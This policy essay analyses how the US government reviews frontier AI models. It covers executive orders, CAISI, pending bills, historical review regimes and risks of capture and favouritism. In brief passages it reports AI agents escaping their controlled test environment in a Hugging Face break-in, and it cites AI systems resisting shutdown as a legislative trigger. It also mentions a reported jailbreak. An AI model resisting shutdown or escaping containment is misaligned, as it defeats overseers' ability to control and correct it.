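President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on very large models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and share their safety test results. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained such models. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter, but never finalized it. The Center for American Progress considers the order's duties small compared with what Trump's officials have built since.

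Trump had campaigned on repealing the order. He revoked it, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. Three days later he told officials to look for any actions they had taken under the order that conflicted with his own policy, and to suspend or rescind them.

The voluntary testing looked weaker but continued. Biden's order had not itself created the AI Safety Institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. The institute's director left within weeks. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, he criticised the use of national security as an excuse for regulation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had been working with Britain's AI Security Institute to help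 OpenAI and Anthropic find security weaknesses in their systems.

The testing's informality may have helped it survive. The companies got expert help and owed nothing in return, and renaming the institute let the administration show a change. The mandatory reports were a better political target. But the evidence comes from only one change of president, and the new officials may have kept the institute mainly because they found it useful.

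The institution's survival is also little evidence of its strength. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has had about $30 million in total funding since 2024. He concedes to critics that its remit has shifted with the administration and that its leaders serve at the commerce secretary's pleasure. A future secretary who disliked testing could keep CAISI open but not replace testing staff who leave.

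### Britain's access to American models

The terms of an informal review can change without an election. American and British evaluators had worked together on American models since 2024, but the Trump administration later asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with Britain's institute before release. It has since reversed that decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of a report in the Telegraph on 11 October. Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented, so the account depends on one newspaper.

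Officials might have based the request on Executive Order 14409. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner. But the order doesn't forbid a developer from showing a model to an ally first, although the unpublished framework might. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed whether it did as an open question, so the reversal may have changed the framework or only withdrawn the request.

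Under the same president, officials apparently restricted an ally's access and then restored it without amending any published document or giving a public reason. This flexibility helped when they restored access, since a formal ban might have taken months to undo. But British evaluators can't plan around access that depends on what American officials want in a given month.

### What a new administration would have to explain

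A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one, without public comments or evidence, and nobody can challenge the president's reasons under the APA. The memoranda with developers are not legally binding, so a company could not sue for breach of contract if the government stopped testing its models.

An agency that wants to repeal a formal rule must normally repeat the process it used to make the rule and give reasons that a court can review. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the agency must show that it knows it is changing course and has good reasons, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully if it now contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

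The Court applied that requirement to an informal programme in *DHS v. Regents* (2020). In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security had issued a memo that let people brought to the country illegally as children apply for protection from deportation and permission to work. About 700,000 people had this protection when the department tried to end the programme in 2017. The Court ruled five to four that the department could end it, but had not properly considered the people who had enrolled in courses, started careers or bought homes in reliance on it. The memo's disclaimer of any rights did not excuse the department from considering that reliance.

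*Regents* is the best precedent for anyone who wants to keep the AI review, since Executive Order 14409 has a similar disclaimer, but the situations are only partly similar. The immigrants in *Regents* had applied to an agency under published criteria and held individual two-year grants, while a trusted partner has, at most, a message clearing it to use a model early. A partner such as a rural bank that had trained staff for early access would first have to find an agency decision to challenge. If it won, officials could probably end the scheme again with a better explanation. Most developers would have little to complain about if the review ended, because they would be freer to launch.

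Claims based on vague guidance are even weaker. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), vaping companies argued that the FDA had changed its standards after they had prepared their applications. The Court largely sided with the FDA, partly because the FDA's guidance had never committed the agency to accepting a particular kind of scientific study. Outsiders who can't read the AI framework would struggle to show that officials had departed from it.

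Informal review may strengthen the government's position over time. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld President Carter's agreement to suspend claims against Iran, partly because Congress had accepted similar settlements for many years. If several presidents controlled AI launches while Congress said nothing, a later president could argue that Congress had accepted this practice too. That argument would be weak today because the practice is new and members of Congress are objecting to it.

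Formal rules can also disappear quickly, especially export rules, which are exempt from most of the APA. When the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden rule on AI chips and model weights, it told its staff not to enforce the rule.

### Three earlier reviews

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when Congress was worried about oil-exporting countries buying American companies. The committee could study foreign investments but not stop them, and it met only ten times in its first five years. In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, which supplied chips to the military. Cabinet secretaries objected, but to block the deal the president would have needed to declare an emergency or find an antitrust violation. Fujitsu withdrew the following March. Much like OpenAI in June 2026, it had faced senior officials who disapproved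 of its plans but had no clear power to forbid them.

In 1988, Congress gave the president the power to block a foreign takeover if he found credible evidence of a threat to national security and no other adequate law to deal with it. That power lapsed in 1990, when Congress let the Defense Production Act expire, but Congress made it permanent the next year. In 2007, after a public dispute over a Dubai company's purchase of port operations, Congress gave the committee itself a basis in statute. In 2018, it made some filings mandatory, mainly because of concern about Chinese investment.

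Most filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to file because a cleared deal is normally safe, while the president can unwind an unreviewed one even years later. Ralls, which hadn't filed before its purchase, was ordered to divest within months. The AI review has no publicly known protection of that kind, so a developer that completes it can't be sure that officials will leave its model alone.

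Team Telecom was the nickname of a group from the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments that reviewed foreign ownership of telecommunications companies. It grew out of the FCC's 1990s policy of deferring to other departments on national security when considering licences. The group had no statute of its own, but the FCC usually waited for its advice, so applicants answered its questions and signed security agreements. Its reviews had no deadline. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied for a licence in 2011, and the group did not recommend refusal until 2018.

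In April 2020 Trump replaced the group with a formal committee under the attorney general. His order limited an initial review to 120 days and allowed 90 more for a difficult case, but the 120 days start only when the chair decides that the applicant's answers are complete. The FCC then adopted matching rules after public comment. The committee remained in place after the change of president in 2021. A president could still abolish it by signing an order, but the FCC would have to change its own rules publicly.

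**The review of cryptography papers** began in 1981. NSA officials feared that academic work on codes would help foreign governments protect their messages, and the agency's director, Bobby Inman, had talked about legislation. A study group of academics and an NSA lawyer instead proposed a voluntary system, with one member dissenting. Authors would be asked to send their papers to the agency before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disputes. Authors did not have to submit their papers, make the changes, or follow the committee's advice.

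Some researchers cooperated, but the agency had little to offer them and no good way to stop them from publishing. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. The scheme faded without formally ending. In the 1990s the conflict moved to export licences, which the government had legal power to require, and led to Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit.

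These histories suggest that a review's survival depends more on leverage than on formality. Team Telecom lasted more than 20 years without a statute because the FCC controlled licenses that applicants needed. The cryptography review had a respectable committee and a written procedure, but anyone could defeat it by copying and circulating a paper. CFIUS did little until Congress gave the president the power to block foreign acquisitions.

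AI developers are more like telephone companies than cryptographers, because there are few of them and they can't launch a model unnoticed. But officials have no licence they can withhold from developers, so the review still depends heavily on goodwill. If the goodwill runs out, the review will probably either fade quietly or end in a public fight that pushes Congress to act. Congress passed the 1988 law, for example, 17 months after Fujitsu withdrew.

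### What the bills would change

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would give officials an explicit power over dangerous models. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) led the sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Neither bill would require official approval before an ordinary launch. The table compares them with the options in the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June.

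| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident, such as an AI resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
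| Decision-maker | Homeland security secretary, through the director of CISA | Commerce secretary | An agency, which might have to go to court |
| Standard | An incident has occurred, and the response is proportionate | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | Specific violations, with the same standards for equally capable models |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Emergency measures end after a set period unless a court upholds them |
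| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, and review by the federal appeals court in Washington | Hearing decided within 30 days of a request; court review once the order is final | Expedited court review |

The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the disputes over Fable or GPT-5.6, because neither model is publicly known to have caused a listed incident. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026) presents the bill as a response to events such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. Even that case could be awkward, since the bill excludes occurrences during "structured testing" and the agents were taking a test when they escaped. Officials would have to argue that the test ended once the agents left their controlled environment. (Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents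 within seven days, but would not let anyone stop a launch.)

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the June shutdown. Before issuing an order, the commerce secretary would normally have to tell the developer about the problem and allow it a chance to make a fix, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have to explain how the developer could get it lifted. At a hearing, the secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

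Court review would come late, however. If Lutnick had used this power against Fable on 12 June, Anthropic could have asked for a hearing by 22 June and might have waited until 22 July for the result. The first order would have lapsed by 27 July at the latest. Until the secretary issued a final order, no court could have suspended the first one, except perhaps on a claim that the Act itself was unconstitutional. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so a judge would probably never have examined them. A request to rescind the order would have been faster, because the secretary must answer it within 14 days, but he would have been reviewing his own decision.

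The most important clause for durability makes this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any official, "including the President", may limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action outside the procedure. Because the clause covers actions that have the "purpose or effect" of "conditioning" a launch, a developer might even sue over a phone call. A judge could decide, though, that a polite request is not an action directed against anyone.

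The clause applies only when officials act substantially because of an *imminent catastrophic* risk. An official who worried about something smaller, or who said the concern was foreign military intelligence, could argue that the clause left export law untouched. This gap is odd because officials would be freer to avoid the new safeguards when the danger they stated was weaker. Congress could close it by covering any restriction based on what a model can do.

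The bill would not give the present testing programme a firm basis either. An earlier draft, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, would have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department, but the FRONTIER Act gives its main duties to a new under secretary for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". It also points out that this official could raise the computing threshold for coverage but never lower it.

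That threshold is 10^26 operations, the number Biden's order used. It has outlasted the order, but it could become outdated if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. The emergency power and the limits on officials would not apply to those models unless Congress amended the law. Rasser suggests a sunset, which would force Congress to reconsider a review agency periodically. That would help with outdated terms, though Congress can miss its own deadlines, as it did when the takeover law lapsed in 1990.

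### Amodei's proposal and the case against licensing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a stronger law than either bill. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June two days before the export letter, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

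Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit an agency's discretion. The agency might have to sue before it could restrict a model. It might be able to act only on specified violations, so officials could not substitute their own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. The lawsuit requirement seems the most useful, because officials would have to persuade a judge who doesn't work for the president. Equal treatment would be harder to enforce if the government kept its benchmark secret, since a developer would need to know how its rivals had scored.

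Licensing has serious drawbacks even with these protections. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and says this is why Anthropic preferred transparency laws in 2023 and 2024. He argues that the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules. His argument is more convincing for hacking, where officials can watch a model break into a system, than for loss of control, where experts disagree about what a test should measure.

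A licence could also protect the companies that already have one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The framework would exempt most small companies, since it covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A challenger close to the frontier would probably still exceed one of those thresholds.

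The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan with OpenAI's milder blueprint, which would strengthen CAISI but not let the evaluator block a launch. Developers would keep the final decision, and officials who thought a launch dangerous might again look for other ways to put pressure on them.

Rasser answers the complaint about delay by arguing that a 30-day review would run alongside tests that developers already carry out. He adds that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown. His argument is persuasive if officials keep to the schedule. China Mobile's seven-year wait is a reason for the law to specify what happens if they miss the deadline.

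The objection most relevant to durability is that every later president would inherit the licensing power. An informal review can fade when officials lose interest, but a licensing law stays until Congress repeals it, and a president who wants to keep the power can veto the repeal. The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override restrictions on particular models. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't do that by a vote of its chambers alone and would have to pass a bill, which the president could also veto.

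### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Rep. Ted Lieu had called for Congress to pass his bill before the end of 2026, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will die and have to be reintroduced.

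Democrats will then control both houses, so they will be able to hold hearings and subpoena the framework. Passing a law will be harder, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and an override needs two-thirds of each house. Democrats may also hesitate to give his commerce secretary a clear power to suspend models.

A bargain is possible because the FRONTIER Act would replace a doubtful power with a secure one. Trump would have to accept the Act's limits on himself, and Democrats would have to trust those limits to restrain him. The history of CFIUS suggests that Congress could avoid a veto by putting the Act in a larger bill. Congress put the 1988 power to block foreign takeovers in a large trade bill and the 2018 changes in the annual defence bill, and a president who vetoes such a bill loses everything else in it.

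## Capture and favouritism

Until Congress passes one of these bills or a similar one, a few officials and companies will settle the terms of the review in private. Critics often warn that this leads to capture, but they use the word for several problems, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### What counts as capture

The classic account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not. Established companies often want the state to protect them from new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since Congress created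 it in 1938.

Nearly every regulation benefits some company, so capture is easy to allege. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), argue that the accuser must say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes the regulation worse but still worth having.

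Developers could capture the AI review by shaping its terms to suit themselves, and the largest could use it to hold back smaller companies or the makers of open models. If officials used the review to reward companies they like and punish those they don't, that would be political control rather than capture, because the government would be steering the companies. It would need different remedies, since protecting CAISI's testers from developers would not protect them from White House pressure.

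Informality makes capture and favouritism easier. Competitors can comment on a proposed rule, but they can't object to an official's phone call if they don't know about it. The official also doesn't have to explain why another company got different treatment.

### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign the AI order on 21 May 2026. The draft would have given the government access to covered models for up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

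David Sacks had phoned the president that morning without telling White House staff. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as AI czar in March to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relays reports that Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting could work as de facto licensing, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

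It is less clear who else intervened. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also called. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that both Musk and Meta said the conversations took place only after Trump had decided. Sources who spoke to Semafor nonetheless credited all three men with persuading the White House. The industry was divided, because Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the draft.

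Trump signed the revised order on 2 June, with 30 days instead of 90. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the administration made few other substantive changes, and that Trump agreed once he felt it had enough industry support. Executives at several of the largest developers had told officials they could not put off an order forever.

Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer", according to CyberScoop. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also credited him with securing a voluntary framework and pushing for the clause that disclaims mandatory licensing. But the leaked May draft already contained both, so if he secured them, he probably did so before the ceremony was cancelled.

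This episode meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test. Policy moved toward what companies wanted, and good evidence suggests that industry pressure helped cause the change, although Trump's own dislike of regulation may have been enough on its own. It is much harder to show that the public interest required 90 days. Ball and Frazier, who supported government testing, had proposed only two or three weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, so CAISI might have struggled to review everything in a 90-day queue. Companies had reportedly asked for 14 days, so they didn't get everything they wanted.

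The change from 90 to 30 days is therefore strong evidence of influence but not of capture. It would look more like capture if the NSA or CISA had warned that 30 days was too short to find and fix the flaws a new model could exploit, and the White House had chosen 30 anyway to please developers. The draft order dated 24 May, which the government is withholding in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, might show what officials were thinking.

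Sacks's position complicates the test. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, says he has extensive AI investments and has steered policy to the industry's benefit. Investments would give him a motive to favour the industry, but he has consistently argued that regulation would help China catch up, and he may believe it.

Companies have also written some commitments themselves. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg pitched September's accord on frontier models at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. A company may draft its own promises without capturing officials, but it would be more worrying if officials accepted the accord as a reason to test less.

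### CAISI's dependence on developers

CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so its testers need to stay on good terms with the companies they test. They also need the companies' knowledge. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, says that developers keep much of what they know about frontier models secret because of competition, and that policymakers receive infrequent and "sanitized" briefings.

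With roughly 30 staff, CAISI would find it hard to close that gap alone. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, as House members noted in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million, including a share of a federal technology loan.

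The president has requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, but his staff prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its duties under the administration's AI Action Plan. If the United States spent the same share of its budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, it would spend $850 million. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, although his bill to establish it in law would provide $20 million.

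Pay affects whom CAISI can hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that qualified testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted people to come for "tours of duty". Testers on short tours have to consider their next job, which may well be at one of the companies whose models they are testing.

CAISI gets some of its tests from industry too. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (The title has an extra S because the administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so a company partly owned by a developer is helping the government measure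 developers' models. CAISI should disclose Meta's stake prominently, but the stake doesn't show that the benchmark is lenient.

Dependence of this kind creates an opportunity for capture. Proof that a developer had used it might show, for example, that CAISI had softened a result after the developer complained, or dropped a test that the developer's model kept failing. No such case is public. But outsiders would now have trouble finding one, because the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. CAISI had a high opinion of Fable's safeguards in June, perhaps because its researchers were too close to Anthropic, or perhaps because the safeguards were good.

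### Large developers and their rivals

Officials discussed the finished framework with companies at the White House on 4 August. No attendance list appears to be public, but the guest list for the cancelled signing in May, which included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, gives some idea of which companies the White House regards as the industry. Gold reported that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the administration's conversations.

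The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation told the president that sharing the framework only with the largest companies might "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported the same concern. The concern is reasonable because a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier in a year can't prepare for a review it has never seen, or tell investors how long the review might delay a launch.

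However, the framework's reported terms mainly burden the leading developers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said that the framework exempts open models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it would probably apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. A review designed by the leading developers to hold back cheaper competitors would be unlikely to exempt those competitors.

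The exemptions help Meta and SpaceX, whose chief executives reportedly lobbied against the May draft. The simpler explanation for the exemptions, than favouritism, is that the companies' models were not as good at hacking. But Ramkumar's sources said developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently, which gives officials some room to decide who is covered.

Economists have a more general concern about compliance costs. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), written before the order, Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than a start-up. He noted that Sam Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for federal licensing. He also quoted the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience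 of competition".

Lyons was criticising mandatory approval, and his argument is weaker against a voluntary review of only the most capable models. Any company that can afford to train such a model can also pay a few people to deal with the NSA. Delay would put new companies at a greater disadvantage than staffing would, because they might have nothing else to sell, while OpenAI could keep selling its older models if GPT-5.6 was delayed.

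*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks has also accused leading developers of exploiting public fear. Anthropic and OpenAI's support for the May draft is consistent with that accusation, but also with a sincere belief that their models are dangerous. Better evidence would be a message in which a developer asked officials to set the threshold to catch a particular rival, or to end the exemption for open models because those models were taking its customers.

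### The value of early access

Choosing trusted partners is probably the easiest part of the review to abuse. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order contains no criteria for selecting them. Suppose two security companies are competing to protect a chain of hospitals, and one gets a powerful new model six weeks before the other. The first company can find flaws in the hospitals' systems that its competitor would miss, and may win the contract before the model goes on general sale.

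Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that this gives officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", though they think the security benefits are worth it. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had said in May that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. She was rejecting an FDA-style licensing system, but a list of approved partners involves some of the same choices.

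Partners may have to give something in return for early access. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may ask them to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A company that wants early access to the next model as well may find it hard to refuse.

Developers can also favour some companies over others, since they seem to propose most of the companies that get access. For example, Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, were among the companies with access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. But they also run a large part of the world's computing infrastructure, so any sensible list of defenders would include them.

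The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the government is withholding the partners' names, so if it did happen, the public might not find out until after the vote. A pattern in the refusals would be evidence of favouritism, for example if officials repeatedly turned down companies that had criticised the president while approving others that do the same work.

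### Was Anthropic singled out?

After the June export letter, Adam Thierer, a technology fellow at the R Street Institute, said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "taking down Anthropic" (quoted in R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described hostility as hard to tell from a concern about safety, given the government's bad relationship with the company.

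The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation, because officials were on much better terms with OpenAI. That evidence is weaker because OpenAI received only a request rather than a legal order like Anthropic's, and because by late June officials had a reason to show that they didn't restrict only Anthropic's models.

An earlier comparison better supports the claim that Anthropic was singled out. In the spring, according to Kahn, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Officials gave less scrutiny to OpenAI's expansion of a similar but less restrictive programme for GPT-5.5 at the time. Tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. The small gap in ability might explain some difference in treatment, but probably not one this large. Rozenshtein also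 noted reports in June that the government did not plan to impose export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

However, officials lifted the controls after 18 days, and there is no public sign that they interfered with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so they were probably not waging a sustained campaign to use the review against Anthropic. They do appear to have treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI in the spring and early summer, and the Pentagon dispute may have been part of the reason. An internal message tying the export letter to that dispute would be the clearest proof of political control.

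Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, had mixed interests. As Rozenshtein pointed out, it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. It therefore stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes sabotage unlikely. But Amazon also builds its own models and sells access to other developers' models. There is no evidence that it reported the weakness for commercial advantage. Still, officials acted quickly on a report from a company with a financial interest in the outcome, and no public procedure required them to have the report independently checked first.

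Since then, the White House has gained more control over the testers. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there to work for Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. CAISI also has no permanent head because Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Collins's *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026).

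Closer supervision may improve coordination, and elected leaders are entitled to set an agency's priorities. But supervision becomes a problem if those leaders also influence test results. A tester who found a favoured company's model dangerous, or a disliked company's model safe, would now have to report it to the people most likely to object.

### The case for close contact

Defenders of the review can reply that reviewers learn from close contact with developers, who built the models and know where the models behave strangely. Testers without that contact would miss things. There are also very few frontier developers, so a private meeting with most of them is an efficient way to consult the industry and isn't necessarily a conspiracy.

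A formal agency wouldn't necessarily be better protected. The airline board in Stigler's example had a statute, public hearings and written decisions, and the airlines still benefited from its refusal to admit competitors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours informal sharing with CAISI partly because it thinks any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power.

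Developers also have less to gain from capturing an informal review than from capturing a licensing board, because an informal review can't legally keep a competitor off the market. This is reassuring about large developers holding back rivals, but less so about political control, because officials took two models off the market in June without a licensing board.

### Remedies

Officials could publish a log of their contacts with developers. Since 1993 the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews agencies' draft rules, has had to disclose its meetings with outsiders about those rules. The AI log could similarly list the date, the people present and the model discussed, and entries about unreleased models could be published later. It would not have included Sacks's call, because he phoned the president directly, but it would have covered officials' conversations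 with OpenAI.

Federal law already makes it a crime for officials, including many part-time advisers, to work on particular matters that affect their own finances. But agencies can grant waivers, and the law doesn't cover work on broad policy. The administration could publish every waiver given to someone who works on the review, and require companies to disclose their investments when they report a weakness in another company's model. It could also bar CAISI's testers from joining a developer soon after they leave, though this might do more harm than good while the centre struggles to recruit.

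More money would make CAISI less dependent on developers, provided it didn't come from them. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund some of NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships, though CAISI would need strict limits on donations from the developers it tests. A larger budget wouldn't protect testers from the White House. It might help to give the director a fixed term and let the president remove them only for good cause, although recent Supreme Court decisions have made such protection legally doubtful.

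The Federation of American Scientists has proposed published criteria for choosing partners, and such criteria would also help with choosing models. A Tech Policy Press article on the framework warns against relying on computing power alone, because developers can structure their training to stay under a limit. It recommends using any trigger only as an initial screen, alongside tests of what the model can do. Officials would still have some discretion, but they would have to explain why they had reviewed one model and not another with similar test results.

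Independent evaluators could make such comparisons possible. The best evidence of unequal treatment in the spring depends partly on the British institute's tests of GPT-5.5, which neither the White House nor an American developer controlled. If American officials let developers keep sharing unreleased models with that institute, outsiders will find it easier to detect favouritism towards one company, and officials will find it easier to rebut false accusations of it.
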